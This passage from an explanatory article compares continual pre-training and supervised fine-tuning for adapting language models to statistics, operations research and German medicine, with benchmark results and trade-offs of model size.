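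Whether domain training works can depend on the starting model. In *StatLLaMA*, Zeng and Huang (2026) tried to build a statistics model from Llama-3.2-3B. When they started from the version without instruction tuning, the model never learned to reason usefully about statistics, even after they added CPT, instruction tuning and SFT. They succeeded when they started from Meta's instruction-tuned version, which already had strong general reasoning that their own training stages didn't reproduce.

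### Why developers use both methods

The clearest test of adding CPT before SFT comes from operations research, the mathematics of planning things like staff schedules and delivery routes. *SLAI T-Rex* (July 2026) describes how the AI Training Platform Team at the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute adapted DeepSeek-V4 to this field. The model reads a problem description and writes a program that a standard solver can run.

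The team ran SFT on the smaller model in the family, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with and without CPT beforehand, keeping the SFT data and settings the same. One test checks whether the program finds the right optimum. A stricter one checks whether its variables and constraints have the same structure as a reference solution:

| Version of DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Right optimum (%) | Right structure (%) |
|---|---|---|
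| Original | 60.5 | 34.3 |
| SFT | 65.9 | 48.7 |
| CPT, then SFT | 71.2 | 59.4 |
| Original, with five worked examples in the prompt | 78.2 | 71.6 |

The team used both methods because they should correct different kinds of error. It examined 1,456 failures of the original model, many of which were presentation errors. In one, the model put formatting marks around its code, so the program failed before it started. Adding five worked examples to the prompt cut errors of this kind from 199 to 59, so the model could already follow the required format. SFT can make it do so by default.

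Other errors occurred because the model lacked the conventions experts use to set up a problem. In a staffing question, it allowed fractions of a worker and got an optimum of 28,125 instead of 28,250. Neither examples in the prompt nor 16 attempts fixed this error. The team taught these conventions through continual pre-training on collected material and on generated documents whose solutions a solver had checked.

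CPT added 5.3 points on the optimum and 10.7 on structure over SFT. The version with CPT was also trained on much more material about the field, so the gain could come from the extra content as much as from next-token training. The generated documents are closer to the varied, explained texts that worked well in the laboratory than to a collection of ordinary documents.

The last row of the table makes the result less impressive. With five examples in its prompt, the untrained model beat the fully trained one on both tests. It averaged 76.0% across all four of the team's tests, compared with 71.8% for the trained model without examples. Training still has the advantage of shorter requests, since they don't need to include examples.

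Problems remain when supervised fine-tuning (SFT) follows continual pre-training (CPT). The trained model still got the structure wrong in about 41% of cases. Each added stage can also make the model forget what it learned earlier, and Zeng and Huang found that the last round of fine-tuning had to be extremely light to avoid this. The combination also gives the model no particular practice in connecting two new facts unless someone writes training text that connects them.

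### What stronger general models change

Switching to a better general model can help more than domain training. On HealthBench, CPT raised Qwen2.5-7B's score from about 0.155 to 0.18, while the newer Qwen3-8B scored about 0.30 without any medical training. In the three-model comparison, the ordinary Qwen2.5-7B did better on German medical questions than Mistral-7B after CPT.

Stronger models also tend to gain less. In the study of eight models, judges' preferences shifted less for Qwen3 than for Qwen2.5. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, improved from 70.2% to 77.3% on the operations research tests, a gain of 7.2 points compared with 11.3 for Flash. Before training, Pro came within two points of the trained Flash.

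Training on medical text also can't easily make up for a model's smaller size when questions test detailed knowledge. On the German MedQA, Qwen2.5-7B reached 54.2% after CPT and merging, while Mistral-Small-24B scored 68.8% without either. The best current models score far higher. GPT-5.6 Luna got 94.7% on the English MedQA, though the comparison is rough because the two versions of the test differ.

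The better argument for domain training is that some organisations can't use the strongest models. Doll and colleagues point out that data protection rules often require German hospitals to run models on their own computers, which favours small ones. CPT can make up for some of the difference in size. Medical training raised Qwen2.5-7B's score against the ordinary 14-billion-parameter version from 0.26 to 0.46, on a preference scale where 0.5 means equal quality. This training took 31 hours on eight H100 GPUs. The 0.5-billion-parameter model took under four hours and its preference score rose about 12 times as much per unit of computing, but the quality it could reach was much lower.

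Better general models also don't help with information that none of them has seen, such as a hospital's internal guidelines or the label of a drug approved last week. In laboratory experiments, CPT on a few raw documents worked worst for this kind of information. Doll and colleagues recommend retrieval from curated medical sources when factual precision matters most, and CPT to make the model write appropriately for the field.
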